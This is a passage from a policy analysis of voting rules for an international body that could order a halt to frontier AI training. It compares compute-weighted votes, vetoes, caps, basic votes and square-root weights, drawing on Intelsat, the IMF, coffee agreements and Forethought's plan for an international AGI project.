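If the others matched the world's recent growth of 2.6-fold a year, they would reach the third row in less than two years. American companies would probably keep buying chips too, since they could still run existing models, so their share should fall by less. But even modest growth elsewhere could leave the United States unable to lift a halt alone at a two-thirds quota. An American government might not agree to a halt if it expected to have less control over ending it.

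Frozen weights, which the Kyoto Protocol used, would prevent this and remove the need to audit chips before every vote. They also favour whoever leads when the halt begins. This may be tolerable for a few months, but Scher and colleagues think a halt could last for decades.

The oil agreement compares supplies with consumption in the last four quarters, after a delay of one quarter, and fixes this base period while emergency measures apply. A trigger body could calculate its voting weights in the same way, so that chips bought after the first worrying test result would not affect the vote. For long halts, it could update the weights at set dates. The data would come from the MIRI draft's register of larger chip clusters, which governments would have to update at least every 90 days.

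However, the oil agreement shows the risk of leaving updates to members' discretion. Its Governing Board reviews the voting weights every year but can change them only by unanimity, so any member can block a cut to its own share. South Korea still has one consumption vote and Germany has seven, although South Korea now uses more oil. A trigger body that needed unanimity to update its weights would in practice freeze them.

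### Whether the largest holder should have a veto

The case for a veto rests on compliance, since the American government would have to carry out most of the halt. *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006), by the economists Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli, models organizations in which no outside authority enforces decisions. In the model, majority rule works only if the members that lose a vote still prefer to comply. If members do not value future cooperation enough, unanimity may be the best rule.

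In a simple model, a government loses C now if it obeys a halt it opposes, gains B from cooperation in every later year, and values each year at a fraction δ of the year before. If defying the halt would end cooperation for good, the government complies when C is at most δB/(1 − δ). B must therefore be at least a ninth of C if δ is 0.9, and at least equal to C if δ is 0.5. A government that expected advanced AI to give it a permanent lead might not fear losing cooperation at all.

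Posner and Sykes reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. According to Forethought's summary, they predict that organisations with similar members will accept lower required majorities, because those members have less reason to fear being outvoted. The members of a trigger body would differ enormously in how much they would lose from a halt. Forethought also finds that the strictest voting rules usually concern money, security or amendments. At the IMF, the 85% rule for amendments and changes in quotas gives only the United States a veto.

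A government without a veto could also leave the agreement. The oil agreement requires twelve months' notice for withdrawal, and Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken roughly four months, so this notice period would let members respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. If the United States gave notice on the day of an unwelcome declaration and had thirty days to stop training, the halt would bind it for about three months. Finke's examples suggest this is a real possibility, since the United States has withdrawn from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and twice begun to leave the Paris Agreement.

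The main argument against a veto is that it lets a government decide whether it should itself be restrained. A trigger body exists because developers and their governments may be tempted to dismiss evidence of danger. If the government with the most to lose can reject any finding, the body will declare a halt only when that government is willing to stop anyway. The agreement could still help by assuring the United States that others would stop too, but it would not restrain a reckless US government.

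Supporters of a veto can answer that a halt the United States ignored would be worse than no halt, because cautious countries would stop while the largest developer continued. But the United States could also comply partly or temporarily. A public finding could help members of Congress, courts, investors and employees who wanted the government to act. If the government needed two partners to overturn the finding, it would have to defend its view of the evidence to them. Three months of compliance could be enough to repeat the tests and secure the model, even if it could not replace a lasting agreement.

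Another option is to exclude the interested party from the vote, as the *Charter of the United Nations* does in some cases. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement. The great powers therefore kept their vetoes over decisions that could coerce them. In a trigger body with a two-thirds quota, excluding the United States would give China a veto, as an American boycott would. If the body excluded China as well, countries with 18% of the compute would make the decision.

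Giving the decision to technical staff also moves some of the conflict to their appointment. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council appoints the head of the technical body and can recall that person. If a trigger body chose its experts by compute-weighted votes, the United States could block any candidate at a quota above 28%. Under the World Trade Organization's *Dispute Settlement Understanding* (1994), a ruling on appeal takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it, so no losing country can block it. But appointments to the appeals body require consensus, and the United States blocked them until, in December 2019, the body could no longer hear cases. To keep its experts independent, a trigger body would need an appointment rule without a veto, or one that kept current members in office until successors were appointed.

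Public statements in 2026 suggest that Washington would insist on a veto if it accepted a trigger body at all. News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports that Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in November that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, his term for AI, and added that "we won't allow that to happen". He also acknowledged that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent warned in November that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide. The two countries' planned dialogue involves sharing information. None of these statements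 suggests that the United States is willing to let other countries order a halt.

China's public position is friendlier to international rules, but not clearly to rules like these. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that when China launched the World AI Cooperation Organisation in July, Xi presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South. Its founding agreement promises "extensive consultation and joint contribution", according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). A rule that gave the United States 72% of the votes and most of that organisation's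 members almost none would be hard to reconcile with these statements.

Beijing would also have a more practical objection, because if votes followed compute, American export policy would help determine how many votes China had. Rediff reports that Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists chips and export controls among the main unresolved disputes. The equal vetoes in the MIRI draft would remove that problem for China, but Washington would have to give China the same power as itself even though China has far less compute.

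These statements are weak evidence of what either government would accept after a serious AI incident or in return for concessions elsewhere. The United States did join the oil agreement without a veto over its emergency measures, but the other members were also oil consumers and shared the same risk.

A compromise might treat short and long halts differently. A staff finding could start a halt of thirty days, the period that the MIRI draft allows for urgent changes, unless members with 85% of the votes overturned it. Any extension would need a positive vote by 85%. The American government could not block the first thirty days alone, but it could veto any extension. China would have no veto at either stage, though with one bloc it could uphold the first finding or block an extension. To prevent the staff from prolonging a halt by issuing the same finding every month, the agreement would have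 to require new evidence for each finding. Thirty days may be too short to settle a dispute about what a model can do, but a longer first halt would require the United States to give up more control before it had agreed with the finding.

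## Intelsat's investment-weighted votes and a 2026 plan modelled on them

Governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites, with members' votes proportional to their investment. The United States held a majority of the votes and later agreed to give it up. In January 2026 Forethought published a plan for a joint AI project that would also allocate votes by investment. In both cases, small details of the voting rule determine how much the United States can do alone.

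Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains why the United States wanted partners for a satellite system it could have built alone. The Kennedy administration hoped for a quick success in the space race and for influence in developing countries, and a network that looked purely American would have been less useful for both. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, so they settled for a minority of the votes, access to the inventions, and a promise to renegotiate within a few years.

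### The interim agreement of 1964

Votes were supposed to follow each country's use of the satellites, but in 1964 the system did not exist yet. Negotiators therefore estimated future use from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American share because it included calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The choice of what to count would also affect votes weighted by compute.

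The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the resulting shares. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, Canada 3.75%, and fourteen smaller members 14.65% together. Each member paid a percentage of the system's estimated $200 million cost equal to its share. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created to represent the United States, paid the American part of $122 million and also managed the system.

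Countries that joined later could receive at most 17% of the votes, taken from the existing members in proportion to their shares. This could reduce the American share to 50.6% but no further. Forethought's history puts the initial American share at 60.1%, which is probably a slip, because the same dilution would then have reduced it to just below half.

Ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, so the United States was a dictator on them. Its only constraint was the quorum, which required the presence of other members who together held at least 8.5 percentage points of the votes.

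Fourteen listed matters had a higher threshold: the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's share by at least 12.5 percentage points, which initially meant 73.5% of all votes. The other members held only 39% together, so the United States could veto decisions on these matters but could not make them alone. The list included the type of satellite, budgets, charges, large contracts, launches and general standards for ground stations. It did not include the approval of individual stations, so the United States had enough votes to admit or refuse any station by itself.

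Britain and France together could supply the extra 12.5 points, but France and West Germany had only 12.2. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so at first every decision on the list needed some European support. The Europeans could have blocked any of these decisions by voting together, but according to Forethought, Britain had insisted that they remain free to vote separately.

For some urgent matters, including budgets, contracts and launches for the first phases of the system, the requirement fell to 8.5 extra points if sixty days passed without a decision. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

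The match lasted only until another country joined. Each newcomer reduced the older members' shares, but the figures of 8.5 and 12.5 stayed the same, so the three countries fell slightly short. New members also weakened the Europeans' position, because once newcomers from outside Europe had about 4.4% of the votes, the United States could get the 12.5 extra points without any European support.

This rule improves on a fixed majority because the requirement rises with the largest member's share. In the central compute example, Intelsat's rule would require 84.5% of the votes, so the United States would need any two of the other three members. With the lower figure of 8.5 points, it would need any one. The United States would still have a veto, because the 12.5-point version gives one to the largest member whenever it has more than 43.75% of the votes. Under that version, if one member has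 more than 87.5%, nothing on the list can pass, because the others cannot supply the extra points. Some counts of training compute put the American share above 87.5%.

Intelsat's members settled most questions unanimously, so its voting record would reveal little about how much power the rules gave each of them.

### The permanent agreement of 1971

The interim agreement required governments to negotiate a permanent one, which took effect in February 1973. According to a note to the text in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), two-thirds of the existing member states had to ratify it, and those states had to hold at least two-thirds of the votes under the old system. The members other than the United States held less than half of those votes. The old rules stayed in force until the new ones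 replaced them, so the United States could have kept its majority by refusing to ratify.

Under the new agreement, each member invested in proportion to its actual share of all use, but its votes depended mainly on its international traffic. A country that used the satellites for ordinary domestic calls could therefore pay for capacity that gave it no votes.

No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the Board of Governors, which ran the system. If a member's use entitled it to more, the other governors split the excess equally.

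The Board could pass a substantive decision if it was approved either by at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or by all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. With 40% of the votes, the United States would have had a veto under the first rule alone, but the second removed it. On a board of twenty, seventeen governors could pass a decision without the United States, so it needed three others to block one. To pass a decision under the first rule, it needed at least three partners with another 26.7% of the votes between them.

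The American share later fell as other countries made more use of the satellites. By 1996 COMSAT's investment share was 19%, still the largest of any member, according to GAO, the congressional auditor. If its share of the votes was similar, the United States would no longer have had a veto even under a plain two-thirds rule.

| Stage | US share | Votes needed | US position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–1973, ordinary decisions | 61%, never below 50.6% | majority of votes cast | dictator, if there is a quorum |
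| 1964–1973, fourteen listed matters | the same | largest member's votes plus 12.5 points | veto |
| Some of these matters after sixty days | the same | largest member's votes plus 8.5 points | veto |
| From 1973, substantive Board decisions | at most 40% | four governors with two-thirds, or all but three governors | neither |
| 1996, substantive Board decisions | 19% of investment | the same | neither |

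Intelsat is a weaker precedent for trigger votes than this history might suggest. Its weighted votes concerned equipment that the members owned together, whereas a trigger vote would order countries to stop using their own machines. The closest question Intelsat faced arose when a country planned a separate satellite system of its own. That question went to the Assembly of Parties, which gave every state one vote and could only make recommendations.

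### The plan for an "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses Intelsat as a model for an international project to build AGI, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The project would therefore control frontier training, as a body voting on a halt trigger would, but it would also do the training itself.

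Under the 2026 plan, the United States would hold 52% of the equity. Eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would together hold 15%. The plan reserves 10% for countries in good standing, meaning those that do not train frontier models without permission or attack members. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would follow equity, except that companies could not vote. China could buy equity but would not be a founder, because MacAskill, who wrote the plan, presumes that the United States would refuse to accept it as one.

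Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States would be a dictator on them. Major decisions need two-thirds of the vote. These include choosing the company that develops the AI, deploying a model, amending the treaty and enforcing its rules.

The list of major decisions leaves out the approval of large training runs. A member may train a model with more than 10^27 operations (a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft) only if the organisation approves and the member accepts oversight to verify that the model will not be able to meaningfully automate AI research. The list also leaves out the organisation's power to change the 10^27 limit. As the plan is drafted, the United States could decide both matters alone.

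The United States could therefore approve a very large run by an American company against the wishes of every other member, and refuse one in any other member country. If a company trained a model without permission, a response would count as enforcement and need two-thirds of the vote. A "responsible scaling policy", with safety conditions for developing more capable models, would also need two-thirds. It might limit which runs the organisation could approve, but the United States could veto its requirements.

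The draft does contain one capability trigger. An expert committee decides, if necessary, when AI has become AGI. Governments then have five years to agree on permanent arrangements, unless 2045 comes first. The finding would start a deadline for renegotiating the votes but would not stop any training. The draft doesn't specify who appoints the experts. If this is an ordinary decision, the United States would choose the people whose finding could lead it to lose its majority, and it might prefer experts who would be slow to declare AGI.

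### Two-thirds of which votes

MacAskill intends the two-thirds requirement to limit American power over the most important decisions. The draft leaves open whether equity that nobody can vote still counts towards the total, and whether the requirement limits that power depends on the answer.

If all the equity votes, the United States has 52%. It can veto a major decision but needs another 14.7 points to pass one. If companies buy the whole 23% and their equity drops out of the count, the United States has 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and can pass major decisions alone. If the reserved 10% does not vote either, its share is 52 out of 67, or 77.6%.

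The draft does not make clear whether the reserved equity would carry votes. It makes votes proportional to equity, but it also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and many countries in good standing would not be members. These non-members would probably have no seat on the board of governors, which is open only to countries with more than 1% of the investment.

| Who can vote | Points counted | US share | US position on major decisions |
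|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with countries buying the 23% | 100 | 52% | veto |
| Founders and countries that buy the 23% | 90 | 57.8% | veto |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | dictator |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | dictator |
| Founders only, but two-thirds of all equity needed | 100 | 52% | veto, shared with other founders |

The last row uses a different reading of "vote share", in which only the founders can vote but a decision still needs two-thirds of all the equity. The founders hold 67% and need 66.7%, so any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block a decision. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, each would have about 1.9% and a veto. The draft could therefore let the United States decide alone or give every founder a veto, depending on how lawyers read "vote share".

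The margin in the third row is also very small. With 51% of the equity instead of 52%, the United States would have 66.2% of those votes and would need a partner. MacAskill does not indicate that he chose 52% for this reason.

The American position would also depend on when the equity was sold. The plan sells the 23% in stages, and unsold equity presumably carries no votes. If so, the United States could at first pass major decisions alone, and would lose this power only when the voting equity rose above 78 points. For that to happen, other countries would have to buy just over one point if the reserved equity voted, or just over eleven if it didn't. The timing of sales is not on the list of major decisions, so the American government could delay them or favour companies as buyers. Excluding a willing country is a major decision, but the United States might still have the two-thirds of the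 votes needed to do so.

China would gain little by buying equity. Even if it bought the entire 23%, it would have at most 25.6% of the votes, well short of the one-third needed for a veto.

The plan's summary would solve most of these problems by also requiring at least two-thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so the United States would need five partners however many votes it had, and any four founders could block a decision. But the draft treaty text omits this requirement.

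The omission matters most if companies buy the 23%. If their equity is not counted, the draft text gives the United States a normalised Banzhaf index of 100% on major decisions. Adding the founders' condition lowers its index to about 25% and gives each of the other eight founders about 9%. The United States keeps its veto in both cases.

Intelsat's own rule would also have avoided the problem. It would have required the American votes plus 12.5 points for a major decision, so the United States would have needed partners under every count in the table.

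The plan also includes physical safeguards. The founders would each hold part of an encrypted copy of the project's models, and two-thirds of them would have to cooperate to decrypt it. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, half of them in the United States. These safeguards could restrain the American government even on decisions it had the votes to make, but the draft treaty mentions neither. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a version of the plan with fuller notes, MacAskill (2026) concedes that the United States plausibly wouldn't accept the switches. In a milder variant, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy them if it thought others were breaking the agreement.

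### Reasons for an American majority

MacAskill gives the United States more than half the votes mainly because he assumes that no such project can succeed without it and that it would not join with less influence. He also thinks the most likely alternative is American domination of AI with no foreign partners, whether through private companies or a government programme. A two-thirds rule that gave allies some say over the most important decisions would be an improvement on that. An American majority would also let the project make routine decisions quickly.

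Besides votes, the United States would gain partners who share the cost, supply skilled researchers, and secure its access to chips and chipmaking machines. These partners could also threaten to withhold the machines, or sell them to China, if the United States refused to cooperate. MacAskill argues that these threats might not need to be very credible, because joining would require little of the United States, which would still control most decisions.

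MacAskill's argument about leverage could also support a smaller American share. In the 2025 history, Forethought points out that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. Yet the plan gives its other founders only 15% of the votes, while Intelsat's had 39% in 1964. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are as important to the supply of chips as he believes, they could reasonably ask for more. The American government might refuse, but it once accepted a time limit on its majority in Intelsat in return for a quick agreement.

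That precedent is less reassuring for AGI. The United States gave up control of a satellite system that other countries could eventually compete with, and the new rules did not threaten its security. A government that controlled the first AGI might be much less willing to give up its votes, and by then its partners might have little left to bargain with.

MacAskill presents the plan as unfinished work he doesn't intend to pursue, and he expects many of the details to be wrong. He calls the choice of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but says it may be the only feasible way to give other countries some control. He also worries that an international project could be slow, make worse decisions, and concentrate more power than well-regulated private development would.

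Since first writing the plan, he has become more unsure whether such a project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that AI systems improving their own software would speed up progress less than he had feared, and that commercial incentives would lead companies to make their systems follow human intentions. Either would weaken the case for putting frontier training under a single organisation, whoever held most of its votes.

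## Caps, equal votes and square roots as ways to shrink the largest share

A country with 72% of the votes has a veto at every quota. If members vote on declaring a halt, rather than on overturning a staff finding, negotiators can remove that veto only by changing the weights. They could cap any one member's share, divide some of the votes equally among all members, or base votes on the square root of compute. All three changes also affect how much a government could gain by joining as several members.

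The tests for dictators and veto players show how far the American share would have to fall.

| Votes needed to pass | US decides alone with | US has a veto with |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | more than 50% | at least 50% |
| At least two-thirds | at least 66.7% | more than 33.3% |
| At least 75% | at least 75% | more than 25% |
| At least 85% | at least 85% | more than 15% |

### Capping the American share

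A cap removes the veto only if it is at most 1 − q, because the other members must be able to reach the quota q without the capped member. The votes above the cap go to the other members. If the agreement divides these votes in proportion to compute, China receives 10/28 of them and all other countries together receive 18/28.

| Votes needed to pass | Highest cap that removes the US veto | China's share | All others' share |
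|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | just under 50% | 17.9% | 32.1% |
| At least two-thirds | 33.3% | 23.8% | 42.9% |
| At least 75% | 25% | 26.8% | 48.2% |
| At least 85% | 15% | 30.4% | 54.6% |

At a 75% quota, the cap removes the United States' veto but gives one to China, which has only 10% of the compute. With the cap at 1 − q, China's share of the votes is 10/28 of q, which exceeds 1 − q at any quota above 73.7%. Negotiators can prevent this by applying the cap to every member. If the United States and China are both capped at 25%, the others have 50% and neither of the two has a veto. At an 85% quota, both would have to be capped at 15%. A general cap of 15% needs at least seven members, since six at the cap would hold only 90% of the votes.

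Another solution is to divide the excess equally, as Intelsat did. Suppose six countries hold the remaining 18% of compute in equal parts. Dividing the 47 points above a 25% cap equally among China and these six would give China 16.7%, so it would have no veto at a 75% threshold.

A cap makes disputes about the American count much less important, since every count puts the United States well above 25%. But if only the United States is capped, China's share of the votes depends heavily on the counting method. China would have 14% of the votes by ownership, 27% by destination, 40% by number of chips, and 41% by training compute if other countries had 5% of that compute.

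The cap also has to be worded as a limit on a member's share of the votes that remain after capping. If an agreement instead let no member cast more than 25 of the original 100 votes and cancelled the excess, the United States would have 25 of the remaining 53 votes, or 47%, and would keep its veto at every quota above 53%. If the agreement also required two-thirds of the original 100 votes, nothing could pass.

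Even a correctly worded cap at 1 − q does little to reduce the American government's power to block motions in practice. The other countries can outvote it only if they all agree, so one friendly country could block a motion by voting no or abstaining. If American allies held another 10% of the votes, the remaining countries could reach a two-thirds quota only if the American share were no higher than 23.3%. A lower cap would also let countries with 28% of the compute order a halt in the country with 72%, and the American government would presumably object to joining on those terms.

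### Vote caps in the coffee agreements

Coffee-trading countries agreed in 1962 to cap each member's votes at 400. The *International Coffee Agreement 1962* (UK Foreign Office, 1965) gave exporting countries 1,000 votes in total and importing countries another 1,000. Each member received five basic votes, and the rest depended on export quotas or average imports.

Many important decisions needed two-thirds of the votes cast in each group. A member with 400 of its group's 1,000 votes could therefore block them, despite the cap. The agreement dealt with this by allowing repeated votes:

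- If no more than three exporters or three importers had blocked a proposal, the council could vote again within 48 hours.
- If no more than two then blocked it, the council could vote a third time within another 24 hours.
- If only one member blocked the third vote, the proposal passed anyway.

Each repeat vote needed a majority of the members present and a simple majority of the votes in each group. A member with 400 votes could not block it alone, because the rest of its group had 600. The largest member could therefore delay a decision for about three days, but needed an ally to stop it. A trigger body could use the same procedure to weaken a veto without lowering the cap further. A three-day delay would probably be tolerable even in an emergency.

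The cap of 400 votes did not apply to votes that a member cast as another member's proxy. Proxies do not create new votes, but they show that a cap on single members does not limit a bloc.

Later coffee agreements set a much weaker cap. Under the International Coffee Organization's *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2022), a member must have less than two-thirds of its group's votes, and a decision without consensus needs 70% in each group. The council can repeat a blocked vote once, but a lone opponent that blocked the first vote can now defeat the proposal by voting against it again. The cap therefore prevents any member from deciding for its group, but a member with more than 30% of the group's votes keeps its veto.

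The International Coffee Organization's *Distribution of votes for the calculation of contributions for coffee year 2025/26* (2025) lists the European Union (EU) with 81.9% of the importing members' coffee imports, which would give it about 795 of the 1,000 votes without a cap. The cap, also in the 2007 agreement, limits it to 666. Japan has 5.6% of imports and 99 votes, about 40 more than it would have if the EU were not capped.

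If all the importers voted and 70% were required, the EU would need 34 more votes. Japan, Russia, Britain and Switzerland could each supply them, but Norway and Tunisia together have only 27 votes. Norway and Tunisia would therefore be dummies, even though the cap increased their votes.

Capping one member also makes the other members' shares less stable. *Redistribution of votes in the Council for coffee year 2025/26* (International Coffee Organization, 2026) reports that Russia and Tunisia lost their votes in March 2026 for not paying their contributions. The EU was already at its cap of 666 votes, so all the suspended votes went to the four remaining importers. Japan's total rose from 99 to 139, although its share of imports rose only from 5.6% to 5.9%. In a trigger body that capped the United States, China could gain votes in the same way whenever a smaller country left.

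### Equal basic votes

Instead of limiting the largest member, an agreement could divide a fraction b of all votes equally among its n members and the rest in proportion to compute. A member with a share s of compute would have (1 − b)s + b/n of the votes. With 50 members, the United States, which has 72% of compute, would have 72 − 70b percent of the votes.

| Votes needed to pass | Equal part that stops the US from deciding alone | Equal part that removes the US veto |
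|---|---|---|
| More than half | 31.4% | just over 31.4% |
| At least two-thirds | just over 7.6% | 55.2% |
| At least 75% | none needed | 67.1% |
| At least 85% | none needed | 81.4% |

The number of members hardly affects these results. At a two-thirds threshold, removing the veto requires distributing 57.7% of the votes equally with 20 members and 54.1% with 190. The oil agreement's formula falls a little short of both figures, since it distributes 90 of its 190 votes equally, or 47.4%.

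Basic votes reduce China's share too. At an equal part of 55.2%, China has 5.6% of the votes, while the 48 members other than the United States and China have 61% of the votes and 18% of the compute. Most of the votes then no longer depend on compute, so an American government that wanted compute to count would have little reason to prefer this rule to equal votes. A small equal part is easier to defend. With a two-thirds quota, an equal part of about 8% is enough that the United States needs at least one partner to reach the quota, and it leaves China with 9.4% of the votes.

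Basic votes reduce Brazil's voting share in the coffee organisation. In October 2025, the 42 exporting members had five basic votes each, which together made up 21% of the exporters' votes. Brazil had 40.5% of exports but only 32.6% of the votes. Fourteen of the smaller exporters were suspended over long-standing debts, which raised Brazil's share to 35.8%, enough for a veto under a two-thirds rule. Under the 70% rule, Brazil would have had a veto even before the suspensions. A trigger body that relied on basic votes would depend on small countries attending and paying their dues.

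According to Forethought, the World Bank Group's investment insurance agency adds parity votes so that developed and developing countries, as groups, have equal totals. A trigger body could similarly give half its votes to the United States and China together and half to all other countries. The United States would then have 43.9% and China 6.1%, so the United States could no longer decide alone but could still block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority. Negotiators would also have to agree on which group each country belonged to, and countries might want to change groups as they built data centres.

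### The IMF's 85% majority

The IMF distributes about 5.5% of its votes equally among its members (Forethought rounds this to 5%). If a trigger body with 50 members did the same, the United States would have 68.1% of the votes, still enough to decide alone under a two-thirds rule.

The rest of the IMF's votes follow members' financial subscriptions, which the IMF calls quotas (here the word does not mean required majorities). The United States has about 16.5% of all votes. Amendments and changes in subscriptions need 85%, and the other members together have about 83.5%, so the United States can veto them by a margin of about 1.5 percentage points. It cannot veto decisions that need 70%.

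The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* puts American voting power at 17.43%, but this appears to be the country's share of subscriptions. The IMF allots 94.5% of votes by subscription and divides the other 5.5%, called basic votes, equally among its 191 members, which gives the United States 16.5%. Basic votes therefore lower the American share by almost one point. They would have to rise to about 14.4% of all votes to remove the American veto over decisions that need an 85% majority. In a trigger body, they would have to exceed 80%, because the United States has a much larger share of compute than of IMF subscriptions.

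Such vetoes can depend on a small margin. According to the World Bank's *United States* page, the country has 16.05% of the votes in the bank's main lending arm and 9.56% in the arm that helps the poorest countries. Amendments in the main arm need 85% of the votes, so the United States can block them alone, with about one percentage point to spare. It can't do so in the other arm, where amendments need 80% of the votes and three-fifths of the members.

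An 85% rule also makes it harder to change the weights later. At the IMF, a new division of subscriptions needs 85% of the votes, so the United States can block any cut to its own share. *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026) reports that a pending review would raise every country's subscription by 50% without redistributing votes. Brazil wants a redistribution, but according to the article, more powerful countries do not want to give up their power, and Japan still has slightly more power than China.

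Even the increase that leaves votes unchanged needs American approval. In October 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent was still working to get it through Congress and called for a new formula before any future realignment, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*. If a trigger body required the same majority to change its voting weights as to declare a halt, the United States could keep whatever veto it started with. A cap or a planned increase in basic votes would therefore have to be in the original agreement.

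*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) reports work by Dennis Leech, who found in 2002 that the United States has much more power at the IMF than its share of votes suggests, and that the 85% majority requirement severely limits the IMF's ability to make decisions. As in the compute example, the US power index falls steeply as the required majority rises, although the United States has a veto only at the higher, 85% majority.

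### Square-root weights

Lionel Penrose, who proposed the absolute Banzhaf measure, also argued that countries in a world assembly should have votes in proportion to the square root of their population. In Napel's explanation, citizens vote by majority within each country, and a delegate then casts the country's vote in the assembly. If every citizen votes by tossing a fair coin, the chance that one citizen decides the national result is inversely proportional to the square root of the country's population. A delegate's power in the assembly should therefore be proportional to that square root, so that all citizens have the same influence over the final decision.

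This argument does not apply to compute, because a country's chips do not cast votes that could differ from one another. Applied to population, as Penrose intended, the rule would give China about twice as many votes as the United States. Using the square root of compute is only a compromise between proportional and equal votes, and negotiators would have to defend it as one.

The square root of 72 is about 8.49 and the square root of 10 is about 3.16. If m countries share the remaining 18% equally, their square roots add up to √(18m). The American share of the votes therefore falls as m rises.

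| Countries sharing the other 18% | US | China | US veto at two-thirds | US veto at 75% | US veto at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.1% | 17.9% | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | 38.5% | 14.3% | yes | yes | yes |
| 18 | 28.6% | 10.7% | no | yes | yes |
| 48 | 20.7% | 7.7% | no | no | yes |

The United States has less than half the votes in every row, so when a motion needs more than half, it can neither pass nor block the motion alone. With a two-thirds quota and six members besides the United States and China, it can pass a motion with China and any two of the six, or with any four of the six. It loses its veto at the two-thirds quota once eleven equal members share the 18%. With a 75% quota it loses the veto at 28 members, and with an 85% quota at 113.

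These figures are the most favourable for the small members, because dividing a given amount of compute equally maximises the sum of the square roots. If one of the eighteen countries held 12 of the 18 points and the other seventeen divided the rest equally, the American share would rise from 28.6% to 33.7%, which restores the veto under a two-thirds threshold. Countries without compute would get no votes, so inviting them would help only if the agreement also included basic votes.

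Taking square roots does less to curb the largest holder's power when compute is highly concentrated. If votes followed training compute, with 89% for the United States, 6% for China and 1% each for five others, square roots would still give the United States 55.9% of the votes, enough to decide alone by simple majority.

The IMF uses a very mild version of this method. Forethought reports that the IMF's formula for subscriptions raises a measure of each economy's size to the power of 0.95, whereas a square root is a power of 0.5. In the example with six small members, a power of 0.95 would lower the American share only from 72% to 69.1%.

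### What members gain by splitting

If votes are proportional to compute, a country that splits into two members keeps the same total. Under a cap, equal votes or square roots, splitting can raise its total. The next table shows the United States as one, two or three equal members. The cap applies to every member, and the row for equal votes assumes a body that starts with 50 members.

| Rule | One member | Two members together | Three members together |
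|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional votes | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Cap of 25% | 25% | 50% | 72% |
| Equal part of 56% | 32.8% | 33.9% | 34.9% |
| Square roots, eighteen small members | 28.6% | 36.2% | 41.0% |

Under each changed rule, the United States has no veto at a two-thirds threshold if it votes as one member, but two American members voting together do. Three American members would undo the 25% cap completely, because each would have 24%.

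The most effective way to split a country into several members depends on the rule. With basic votes, the amount of compute in the new member hardly matters, so a tiny territory with no chips adds as many votes as half the country would. With square roots, an equal split is best, and k equal parts have √k times the votes of the whole before the agreement rescales all votes to 100%. Even a small split helps, since moving one of the 72 American points into a separate member would raise the combined American share of votes from 28.6% to 30.8%. If every country split into the same number of equal parts, nobody's share would change, but the body would have many more seats.

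Merging has the opposite effect. If the six small members in the square-root example formally merged into one member, their combined share would fall from 47.1% to 26.7%. The American share would rise to 53.4%, enough to decide alone by simple majority. Small countries would do better to keep their seats and agree privately to vote together.

### Bounds on false-name manipulation

Splitting can change a member's power index even when votes are proportional. Computer scientists call this false-name manipulation because they first worried about people opening several accounts online. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with three members that have two votes each. If a decision needs all six votes, each member has a third of the power. If one member then splits into two with one vote each, there are four veto players, and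 the two parts together have half the power.

If only five votes are needed, the same split is a mistake, because the two parts together have a sixth of the power on the Shapley–Shubik index and a quarter on the normalised Banzhaf index. A split can also lower a member's power on one index and raise it on the other. With weights of 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and a quota of 5, splitting the largest member in two lowers its combined Shapley–Shubik index from 40% to 33.3% but raises its combined Banzhaf index from 29.4% to 33.3%.

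Aziz and colleagues prove limits on how much splitting a member in two can change its combined index.

| Index | Largest possible result | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 2n/(n + 1) times the original | 2/(n + 1) times the original |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 2 times the original | 1/n times the original |

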